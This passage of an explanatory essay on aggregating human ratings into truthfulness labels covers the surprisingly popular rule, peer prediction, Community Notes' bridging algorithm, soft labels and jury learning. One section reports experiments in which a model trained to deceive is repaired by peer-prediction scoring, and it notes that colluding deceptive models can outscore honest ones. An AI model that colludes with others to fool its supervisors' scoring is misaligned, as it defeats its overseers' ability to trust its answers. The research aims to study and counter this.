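Prelec designed the truth serum for subjective questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used the same comparison to aggregate answers to factual questions, choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people predicted on average that 75% would, then "no" has 35% of the vote against a predicted 25%. The rule therefore chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg, while a majority vote would choose "yes".

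*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule relies on an asymmetry. People who know about Harrisburg also know that many others will guess Philadelphia, while people who guess Philadelphia expect most others to agree with them.

To see why this can work in general, suppose everybody knows that "yes" would get 90% of the vote if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% if it were not, but not which is the case. Each person then predicts a weighted average of the two figures. For example, "yes" voters might predict 78% and "no" voters 70%, for an average of about 75%. Because the predictions lie between 65% and 90%, the actual vote of 65% has to fall short of their average, whereas the 90% vote "yes" would get if Philadelphia were the capital would exceed it.

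The rule cannot help if nobody knows the answer, or if those who do know it cannot foresee other people's ignorance. It can also favour a false belief that is concentrated in one camp. Suppose 30% of raters believe a false rumour from their own media and expect 20% of people to believe it, while the other 70% have never heard it and predict 5%. The rumour gets 30% of the vote against an average prediction of 9.5%, so the rule selects it. A misinformed minority can produce the same pattern of votes and predictions as a well-informed one. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that everybody already knows how widely the belief would spread if it were false, which is plausible for state capitals but much less so for political rumours.

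The rule has had mixed results with language models. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted it to text and tested it with two early models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. The rule raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, but the questions in that set invite popular misconceptions, which gives an advantage to a rule that discounts popularity.

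Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used a wider range of questions. They gave five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, 335 two-choice questions from four sets, and asked each model for its answer and its estimate of the share of models that would give the same answer. None of the five rules they tried, including the surprisingly popular rule, consistently beat a single answer from one model. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. That figure exaggerates the rule's failure, because the exam's compilers kept questions that leading models had got wrong.

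The models share their mistakes, which is the more general problem. When several of them erred on the same question in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. They even tended to agree when asked to pick A, B, C or D in response to a random string of characters. Such a group seldom contains a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the others will answer wrongly.

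Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, found a smaller deficit when four models judged 871 code review items. Every variant of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote, but the variants reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and how often the labels are right, by 21% to 32%. They may therefore be more useful for estimating confidence in a label than for choosing it.

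### Training a model on peer prediction scores

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to whole written answers. The goal was to supervise models that are more capable than any person or other model available to check them.

In slides for a talk on the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, though three seems obvious. The person who set the puzzle for the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance test, got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. The better-informed person is therefore better at predicting the other's answer.

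Paying people to predict others while remaining unpredictable themselves would not work, because they could make careful predictions and answer the puzzle at random. The researchers instead give the predicting to a separate model. They call it the "expert", although it can be very weak, so "predictor" is a clearer name. For each question, every model's answer takes a turn as the source, with the other models' answers as targets. The predictor sees three earlier questions with the answers that both models gave, followed by the new question and the source's answer. It then calculates the probability of the target's exact text, and repeats the calculation without seeing the source's answer. The source earns

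ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

summed over all targets and predictors. If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. At no point does the predictor judge whether either answer is right.

When everybody shares a prior, the expected score equals the mutual information between the answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting an answer cannot increase it, so honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. Uninformative answers score zero, which corrects the flaw in the 2004 scheme. But a group that consistently swapped "true" and "false" would get the same score as an honest one, provided the predictor had learned the swap.

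A second theorem does not assume a common prior, but it requires large, diverse groups of models and predictors. On a four-option question where no one ever gives any option less than a 1% chance, its formula requires about 7,600 of each to guarantee, with 95% probability, that a model can gain no more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the main training experiment used four models and one predictor, so the theorem does not explain the experiment's success.

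For that experiment, the researchers assembled 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and set the answer key aside. They first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they generated answers with four copies of the original Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with SmolLM-135M, a predictor about sixty times smaller. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a judge model to grade each answer directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

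Peer prediction's advantage over direct judging was greatest when the supervising model was much weaker. Judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a predictor that can nearly solve the question itself gains little from the source's answer. A weak predictor has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and lowers the source's score more.

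The same pattern appears in the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct:

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All of these correlations are low, partly because correctness is a yes/no variable. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, worse answers got better scores. The largest judge had the best result in the table. A developer with a strong judge it can trust should probably use that judge.

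Size only partly explains the results. In another test, a predictor with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above its deceptive version on 80% of questions. But a 3-billion-parameter predictor did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance, and a 7-billion-parameter predictor did so for a much smaller model on 81%. Developers would need to test a predictor on questions with known answers before relying on it, as the researchers recommend.

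Collusion is a more serious limit. When at least two of four models were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter predictor gave the deceptive models higher scores than the honest ones. A 360-million-parameter predictor still scored the honest models higher when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were. The proof that the method rewards honesty covers only the case where one model lies and the others are honest, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem.

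### Honest reports can still be false

Like any incentive to be sincere, peer prediction does not correct sincere mistakes, so the developer still needs a separate argument that honest raters' beliefs are true. The surprisingly popular rule provides one, but only if its own assumptions hold.

The repair of the damaged Llama mainly tested honesty, because the model had been accurate before it learned to deceive and the training restored much of that accuracy. The same training had little effect on ordinary models such as an undamaged Llama, so the experiment gives little reason to expect it to correct a model's sincere mistakes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers better evidence of gains beyond a model's original accuracy. It used a similar measure of how well models' answers predict one another to adjust the strength of training, and it improved accuracy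 without any labels, though all its benchmarks were in mathematics.

Outside the sciences, the link between score and truth is much weaker. Qiu and colleagues found that average score and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that priors differ less in scientific subjects. Popular misconceptions may also contribute. In theory, a correct answer is as useful as a common error for predicting what others will say, but only if the predictor has learned that the error is common. A small model shown the correct capital of Pennsylvania, "Harrisburg", may not predict that other models will answer "Philadelphia". The general knowledge result is a poor sign for truthfulness labels, because many of them concern that kind of claim.

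The method also gives no reward for knowledge that only one rater has. If Alice alone has read a court record and everyone else relies on a rumour about it, her report of what the record says does not help predict anyone else's answers. Qiu and colleagues propose using a group so large and varied that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but in their slides they describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

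## Requiring agreement across divides: bridging

Peer prediction can reward two raters who agree only because they follow the same party. Bridging gives this kind of agreement less weight, using raters' past judgments to identify who tends to agree with whom.

The first argument for bridging is that it makes labels harder to manipulate. A camp can win a simple vote count by recruiting members or creating fake accounts, but extra votes from one side achieve little when labels depend on support from the other. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues describe how this shaped Community Notes, the programme they built for the social network X. Anyone can download the programme's code and data and look for ways to game it, so the team could not simply add up votes. They spent a long time on variants of PageRank, the algorithm Google uses to weight search results, before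 choosing the bridging algorithm that did best in their tests.

Bridging may also earn wider trust. Platforms used to leave decisions about misleading posts to their own staff or to professional fact-checkers, and many users accepted neither. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of US Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Readers who regard a correction as partisan are unlikely to learn from it, even if it is right.

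In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that social media feeds encourage people to write inflammatory posts, because the feeds mostly select posts that are likely to attract clicks, replies and shares. They would instead rank posts by signals such as "diverse approval", so that the top post is one that both sides like. They aim to build mutual understanding and trust across divides, and they say explicitly that they do not want to make everybody believe the same things.

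That argument is about conflict, so using bridging to label truthfulness requires a further claim. Baxter and colleagues claim that when people who have disagreed substantially in the past agree that a note is helpful, the note also tends to be very accurate.

Suppose camp P accepts every claim that flatters it, true or false, so its endorsement carries no information. Camp Q dislikes these claims and accepts 50% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. If true and false claims are equally common, a claim that Q accepts has a 91% chance of being true. A claim that Q rejects still has a 34% chance of being true, because Q also rejects half of the true ones. In this example, agreement across the divide is strong evidence that a claim is true, but disagreement is only weak evidence that it is false.

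### What contributors write and rate

The programme began on Twitter as Birdwatch, with a first pilot in January 2021 open to a few hundred users in the United States. A contributor who thought a tweet was misleading could write a short note giving context, usually with a source. Other contributors rated the note "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and later also "Somewhat Helpful", and could tick reasons for their rating. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 such reasons, eight for helpful notes and ten for unhelpful ones. One of its examples is a post claiming that mRNA vaccines permanently fuse into human DNA, with a note explaining why that is misleading.

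At first, Birdwatch showed notes only on a separate site and selected them by supermajority, requiring 84% of a note's ratings to be "Helpful". After 45 weeks, Wojcik and colleagues report, 2,558 people had written 15,368 notes, and 7,544 people had supplied about 160,000 ratings. The team used these ratings to develop the bridging algorithm, which it tested for some months by showing notes to about 20% of US users. Notes became visible across the United States in October 2022 and worldwide in December.

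Contributors originally signed their notes, but early participants did not want their names attached to a tweet from the president, so the team made the programme anonymous. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that almost two million notes are available for download. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, describes a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that also requires agreement between people who have disagreed before.

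AI systems now write some of the notes on X, but human raters still decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that drafts notes with two versions of the Grok model. It picks the best draft from each version and deletes proposed notes if contributors' early ratings suggest they will never be displayed.

### The scoring model

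The ratings form a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty, because most people have rated few notes. The algorithm converts "Helpful" to 1, "Somewhat Helpful" to 0.5 and "Not Helpful" to 0. It then explains the filled cells by matrix factorisation, a method that fits a few numbers for each rater and each note. Its prediction of rater u's rating of note n is

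r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The global intercept μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept i_u is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a strict one. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept i_n captures the support for the note that the other terms do not explain, and the algorithm uses it as the note's score.

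Suppose μ is 0.3, the rater's intercept is 0.1, the note's intercept is 0.2 and the note's viewpoint factor is 0.4. For a rater at +1 on the axis, the predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1, or "Helpful". For an equally lenient rater at −1, it is 0.2, which is close to "Not Helpful".

The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints from the pattern of their ratings, without any data on their politics. Suppose Ann and Ben rate one note helpful and a second unhelpful, while Carl and Dora do the reverse. All four are equally lenient and both notes get equal support, so the intercepts cannot explain why the ratings differ, but the product of the rater's and note's factors can. With μ at 0.5, Ann and Ben at +1, Carl and Dora at −1, and the two notes at +0.5 and −0.5, the formula reproduces all eight ratings exactly. Reversing every sign would work equally well, so which side is positive is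 arbitrary. According to *Community Notes by X*, an independent explanation of the algorithm, negative factors on X roughly match the American political left and positive ones the right.

To fit the numbers, the algorithm begins with provisional values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce

Σ [ (r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²) ],

where r_un is the actual rating, r̂_un is the prediction and the sum covers every rating in the table. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The others, known as regularisation, penalise large fitted values, so that the model does not read too much into a handful of ratings. Wojcik and colleagues needed such a restraint. After they removed notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, they had 124,241 ratings from which to estimate about 20,700 numbers, or six ratings for each.

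Much of the bridging also comes from the two penalties. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i at 0.15 and λ_f at 0.03, so an intercept is penalized five times as heavily as a viewpoint factor of the same size. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and raises a note's intercept mainly where viewpoint is not enough. Suppose a note is rated only by members of P, whose viewpoints are +1, and all of them call it helpful. Its ratings then exceed a μ of 0.3 by 0.7. The loss is lowest with a viewpoint factor of 0.57 and an intercept of only 0.11, so the model attributes the unanimous praise mostly to the note's appeal to P.

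Wojcik and colleagues chose these penalties because they considered showing a bad note worse than failing to show a good one. A note becomes "Currently Rated Helpful" and appears under the post if its intercept is at least 0.40, and becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful" if its intercept is −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and thresholds. But X has not always used the same lower limit, and *Community Notes by X* also found −0.04 in the documentation.

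### Items A and B under the model

In the earlier example, items A and B tied under majority vote. All 80 raters in camp P and none of the 20 in camp Q endorsed A, while 80% of each camp endorsed B.

To see how the bridging model separates them, fix the viewpoints at +1 for P and −1 for Q, set the rater intercepts to zero and μ to 0.3, and ignore the penalties for now. The model then has to match each camp's average rating of an item:

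P's average = 0.3 + i_n + f_n

Q's average = 0.3 + i_n − f_n

Adding the two equations removes the viewpoint factor, so the intercept is the mean of the two camps' averages, minus 0.3. For item A, the intercept is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.3 = 0.2, with a viewpoint factor of 0.5. For item B, it is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 − 0.3 = 0.5, with a viewpoint factor of zero. Only B passes the threshold of 0.40. The calculation does not use the sizes of the camps, so the result would be the same with 20 raters from P and 80 from Q, unlike under majority vote.

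With the published penalties restored, A's intercept is 0.17 and B's is 0.41, so B only just passes. Camp size now has a small effect, and swapping the two camps' sizes lowers A's intercept to 0.15. If P instead brought in 8,000 raters, all endorsing A, against Q's 20, A would have 99.8% of the votes, but its intercept would fall to 0.12. With so few dissenters, the fit can attribute almost all of A's support to viewpoint.

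Baxter and colleagues describe this resistance to manipulation, and it is strong against a camp whose members openly vote together. But the example fixes everyone's viewpoint in advance. On X, the algorithm infers viewpoints from ratings, so contributors can choose their ratings to influence the viewpoint it infers.

### An average over camps

The note intercept in the example is an average, so strong support in one camp can partly make up for weak support in the other. A note that all of P and 40% of Q endorse has an intercept of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 without the penalties, which is just enough to pass, even though most of Q rejected it. Either camp can therefore block a note if more than 60% of its members reject it, however much the other camp supports it, but a simple majority is not always enough.

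Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations that Taiwan has used for digital policy, combines groups' votes differently. Participants vote on one another's comments, and the software groups participants by their voting patterns. It then promotes comments with high "group-informed consensus", which in its simplest form is the product of the groups' rates of agreement. The product is 1 × 0 = 0 for item A and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for item B.

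| Item | Endorsed by P | Endorsed by Q | Share of 80 P and 20 Q | Note intercept, without penalties | Polis product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| C | 100% | 40% | 88% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Items C and D tie on the note intercept, but D has the higher product because multiplication favours evenly spread support. If everyone in a group rejects an item, its product is zero, however many other groups support it. The product also depends on the number of groups. Support of 80% in each of two groups gives 0.64, but the same support in each of five groups gives 0.33, so a developer would need a different threshold for each number of groups.

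Polis must assign each participant to a group. Wojcik and colleagues preferred to place raters on a continuous scale, which avoids splitting people near the middle into separate groups. A rater at 0.1 and one at 0.9 are on the same side, but the model predicts that the first will react only mildly to a note's slant. However, a continuous model doesn't define groups, so nobody can directly check whether each group approved a note.

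Wojcik and colleagues found that most Birdwatch notes were highly polarised and that the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts had viewpoint factors closer to zero. The notes form a diamond on a chart of intercept against viewpoint factor, partly because ratings cannot exceed 1. In the example, P's average of 0.3 + i_n + f_n cannot exceed 1 either, so a note with a factor of 0.5 can have an intercept of at most 0.2. Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm imposes the diamond shape to some extent and that different penalties might produce a curved diamond or a star.

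### The production pipeline

X has added many steps to this model. Its own documentation describes them most fully, especially the revisions of 1 March 2025 (X's *Update ranking-notes.md*, 2025) and 18 March. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes much the same pipeline. Each model in it still gives a rater only one viewpoint factor, so it cannot represent a second axis of disagreement.

The pipeline runs several models, each on a different part of the ratings, and then reconciles their results. The Core model covers regions where the programme is well established, such as the United States, and the Expansion model covers regions that joined recently. Each topic model uses only the notes on one subject. X assigns posts to subjects by first looking for particular words and then training a classifier to catch posts that lack them. *Two Fault Lines* also lists models for particular groups of raters.

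The Core model fits the ratings, removes raters whose judgments too seldom matched the provisional result, and then fits the remaining ratings again. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues published in 2022, raters had to match that result at least 66% of the time. To stop people from copying a known result, the match rate counted only the first five ratings from a note's first 48 hours. Raters who had written notes also needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The topic models skip this filtering because X found that it left them with too few ratings.

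The filter is a form of reliability weighting in which each rater's weight is one or zero. It is circular in the same way as Dawid and Skene's method, because the first round's results determine whose ratings count in the second. But a rater must match a bridged result instead of a majority, so a large camp cannot disqualify a small one merely by outvoting it.

Further checks make it harder for a note to qualify:

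- The algorithm refits the model with extra, extreme ratings from imaginary raters to see how far the note's score moves. *Community Notes by X* reports that a note has to pass on the lowest score this produces.
- The note's viewpoint factor has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as *Two Fault Lines* notes. In the example above this rule would never matter, since an intercept of 0.40 already limits the factor to 0.3, but real raters' viewpoints are not fixed at 1.
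- If enough raters choose the same negative reason, such as bias or poor sources, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50.
- The threshold also rises if the reason "Incorrect" is "surprisingly popular" among raters whom the algorithm did not expect to choose it. In a severe case the note cannot become Helpful at all.

The rule about "Incorrect" resembles Prelec's surprisingly popular answer, except that the expectations come from a statistical model instead of raters' predictions. It is also one of the few parts of the pipeline that deal directly with whether a note is accurate.

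In the March 2025 revision, X added a separate way for a note to be labeled Not Helpful, which requires raters on both sides of the axis to agree that the note is bad. At least three raters on each side must have judged the note, each side's average helpfulness must be 0.4 or lower, and the mean of the two averages must be 0.3 or lower.

A note that passes every check waits at least 30 minutes before it appears. According to X's revision of 18 March, another model predicts during this wait whether the note will keep its Helpful status as more ratings arrive. If the prediction is unfavourable, the note can wait up to 180 minutes. This model can only delay a note, and the matrix factorisation determines its final status. A note can also stop being displayed later, because the algorithm keeps recalculating its score from new ratings.

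X publishes the code, and releases the notes and ratings every day, so outsiders can check the results. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the algorithm and obtained the same status as X for 99.8% of notes. The company says it has no button for promoting or demoting an individual note. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues in *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023) that the system comes surprisingly close to "credible neutrality", because its rules are open and no selected group of experts chooses the notes.

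The openness lets anyone check that X followed its rules, but X still writes those rules. Its staff chose the penalties, the 0.40 threshold and the filters, each of which affects which notes people see. Once the example included the penalties, B passed by less than 0.01, so a slightly stricter setting would have left it unlabelled.

### Do both sides find the notes helpful?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. They randomly assigned respondents to see a misleading tweet either alone or with a note, then asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. Other respondents rated how helpful the notes were.

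In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by the bridging algorithm, matrix factorisation, made respondents 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Respondents also found the bridging algorithm's notes more helpful than those chosen by the simpler rules, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. The larger gain among Republicans would make sense if simple voting had favoured notes that appealed mostly to the left.

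The 41% figure probably overstates the algorithm's effect. The researchers used the December survey to choose among several candidates, and the best performer in such a comparison has usually been helped by luck. A new survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents, found a reduction of about 26%. That survey also included some notes whose scores were too low for display, which may explain part of the difference, and it included no notes chosen by the old rule for comparison. It does support the claim that the selected notes appeal across parties, though nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The notes' effect on belief did not differ significantly between the parties.

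These results concern persuasion. Wojcik and colleagues call a note "objectively informative" if it improves readers' understanding, and measure this by whether it makes readers less likely to agree with a potentially misleading tweet. A false but convincing note could also pass this test.

### Helpful is not the same as true

The note intercept measures how helpful people across the axis find a note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses it directly as a "helpfulness score" when comparing versions of AI-drafted notes. People may find a note helpful because it is accurate, but also because it is clearly written or neutral in tone. An accurate note can fail because it sounds argumentative, or because the post was an obvious joke and raters thought it needed no note. Xing and colleagues list "note not needed" among the most frequent reasons for unhelpful ratings,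 and this reason doesn't indicate whether the note is true.

A developer who wants truthfulness labels also has to infer from a note's status whether the post is true. If a Helpful note states that a post is false, the post is probably false. But a post may lack a Helpful note because it is true, because nobody wrote a good note, or because the raters split.

Suppose item A is an entirely accurate note that Q rejects out of loyalty. With an intercept of about 0.2, it stays at Needs More Ratings, and better evidence will change that only if it persuades a good part of Q. This true note then has the same label as a note that nobody has had time to rate. In the two-camp calculation at the start of this section, half of all true claims that flattered P would have received this label.

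According to Xing and colleagues, more than 90% of notes never become visible. Baxter and colleagues point out that many of these are no loss, because contributors write plenty of inaccurate or badly worded notes. But *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. Notes did appear on some 27,000 posts, and about half of those notes concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle.

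Baxter and colleagues, by contrast, say that most of what people see in Community Notes deals with highly controversial subjects, including elections, immigration and abortion. Both accounts could be right, since a few notes on political posts may attract far more readers than many notes on celebrities. Even on the most divisive subjects, the team says, opponents often agree about concrete facts, such as that a video of a bombing is two years old and comes from another conflict. They seldom agree on broad statements, such as that an election was fair.

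The team also defends leaving disputed notes unpublished. They see little point in displaying a correct note that will not change anyone's mind, and readers who think it biased may lose trust in all the other notes. That policy is reasonable for public notices but not for training data, because the developer needs to know whether the statement in item A is true, whether or not Q would accept it. A developer who treated Needs More Ratings as "false", or left such items out of the training set, would lose true statements mainly on the subjects where the camps disagree most.

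Requiring agreement across a divide removes errors that divide the camps, but not errors they share. If 80% of P and 80% of Q believe that humans typically use 10% of their brains, a note repeating the claim gets the same score as item B. Baxter and colleagues say that the algorithm almost works better on polarised topics, because raters will accept a note with a slightly weaker source when everyone agrees.

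## Keeping the disagreement in the label

A developer who keeps the individual ratings can tell a disputed note, such as item A, from one that hardly anyone has rated. Researchers who recommend this argue that disagreement often provides information about the item, and that any rule that produces a single answer discards that information.

### What a single label discards

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, developed this view from work on medical texts. They asked crowd workers and medical experts which relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in medical scans, to a rare disease. Some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". Under the official definitions, a cause must be enough to produce the disease, whereas a side effect is only something a drug may lead to. But most experts could not tell which the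 sentence expressed. A majority vote would pick one relation and hide the fact that the two overlap.

Disagreement can also show that a sentence is a poor training example. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every rater chose "treats" as the relation between the two. Raters disagreed about the relation in another sentence, which said that DDT was used in the Second World War against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Aroyo and Welty would give that sentence less weight in training. They found that stricter instructions reduced such disagreement but did not improve the data, because raters then chose answers they did not believe.

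They do not accept every answer as a perspective. A rater who consistently disagrees with both the crowd and nearly every other individual rater counts as low quality. A rater in a like-minded minority passes this check, but Dawid and Skene's method would tend to mark the whole minority as unreliable.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, similarly separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible differences in judgment. She calls these differences "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She grants that a single correct label makes sense where people largely agree on the answer, as with the capital of Italy. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, use the term "data perspectivism" for keeping disagreement in the label, and extend the approach beyond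 matters of taste to medical decisions.

Aroyo and Welty make the strongest claim, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Their evidence does not support so broad a claim, because the raters judged what a sentence expressed, not whether it was true. In one case, medical experts marked haemophilia as a cause of a joint disease because they knew it was, although the sentence mentioned only a "relationship". Aroyo and Welty treated this as a fault in the experts' reading, which makes sense only if what a sentence expresses is a separate question from what is true.

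### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep a split is a soft label. If seven of ten raters call a claim true, the label is 70% true and 30% false. The developer then trains the model to output a probability q of "true", usually by minimising the cross-entropy between the label and the output:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.3q = 0.7(1 − q), so the best prediction is 70%. The loss there is 0.61, against 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 1.39 for one of 99%. If the developer first took a majority vote, the loss would be −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 100%, so training would push the model towards certainty. Using the ten ratings as ten separate training examples gives the same result as the soft label, because seven terms of −ln q and three of −ln(1 − q) average to L(q).

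A soft label needs more raters than a majority vote does. If 70% of a large pool would call a claim true, three raters drawn from it will all say "true" about a third of the time, giving a label of 100%. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the distribution of answers stabilized only at about 15 raters per sentence.

Even a precise soft label doesn't show which raters disagreed. Items A and B both get a soft label of 80%, although the camps disagree with each other only on A.

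### Predicting each rater

To preserve disagreement between raters, a developer can train a model to predict each rater's verdict separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with BERT, a language model that converts each text into a list of 768 numbers. They fed these numbers into a separate small classifier, or "head", for each rater. For each training post, they adjusted the shared BERT model and only the heads of the people who had rated that post. The finished model predicts each rater's verdict on a new post, and the developer can count the verdicts, weight them or leave them separate.

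Their main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had judged the posts for hate speech, with about three raters per post. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. A majority vote of the model's 18 predictions, one for each rater, scored 59.5 out of 100 against the raters' majority label. A model trained directly on the majority labels scored 57.3. Davani and colleagues suggest that the majority labels were inconsistent because different people rated different posts, so the same phrase could be labeled hateful in one post and acceptable in the next. Each rater's own judgments were probably more consistent.

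The gain did not carry over clearly to emotions. Raters agree poorly on these, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, the collection of Reddit posts that Davani and colleagues used. Their model beat the ordinary one on two of six emotions. After they dropped raters with few ratings, it did better on four, but the two models' ranges of scores largely overlapped.

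The separate predictions were more useful for flagging uncertain items. If a share p of the heads predict "hateful", their variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. This variance tracked the raters' disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's confidence did. On the Gab posts, it averaged 0.049 when the model's prediction matched the majority label and 0.170 when the prediction did not. A developer could send high-variance items to a human reviewer. But if every head labels the same myth as true, the variance is zero and the myth would not be sent for review.

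### Choosing a jury

Even with a model of every rater, someone must choose whose predicted judgments determine the label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives that choice to the developer, who specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws matching raters at random from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the new item, and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median of the averages, so that a few unusual juries have little effect.

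The model predicts a juror's rating by combining the text with what it has learned about that person and their groups, as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary model, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Using only the rater's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for differences between people within the same group.

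Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries, which had 2.9 times the dataset's proportion of non-white raters. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary model's verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of raters had disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37% on the others.

Gordon and colleagues want developers to publish the composition of their juries, which would show whose judgments count, a choice that stays hidden under majority vote. They concede that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. For toxicity, choosing jurors is still reasonable, since a forum has to decide whose offence counts.

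Gordon and colleagues also name misinformation as a possible use, but the method is harder to defend there. A jury from camp P would call item A true, while a jury from camp Q would call it false. People targeted by a comment may deserve more say over whether it is offensive, but being the subject of a claim does not make someone right about it. Knowledge is a better reason to give some raters more weight, as Gordon and colleagues suggest doing for doctors with particular training in a dispute over a scan. The developer then needs evidence of who knows more, which the jury method does not supply.

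### The 2025 shared task

The broadest recent comparison of these methods is a competition called Learning With Disagreements. Its 2023 round used only subjective tasks, for which *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate". In the third round, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict each item's soft label, and the other was to predict each rater's answer.

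The organisers switched from cross-entropy to distances between the predicted and actual distributions for scoring soft labels, because earlier work had found that cross-entropy behaves oddly. For example, a perfect prediction of a 70/30 split has a loss of 0.61, while an imperfect prediction of 90% on a unanimous item has a loss of 0.11. On irony, the best team's soft labels were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every item the same distribution.

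In the second task, error is the share of answers that a system got wrong or, for ratings on a scale, the average distance from the true answer as a share of the scale:

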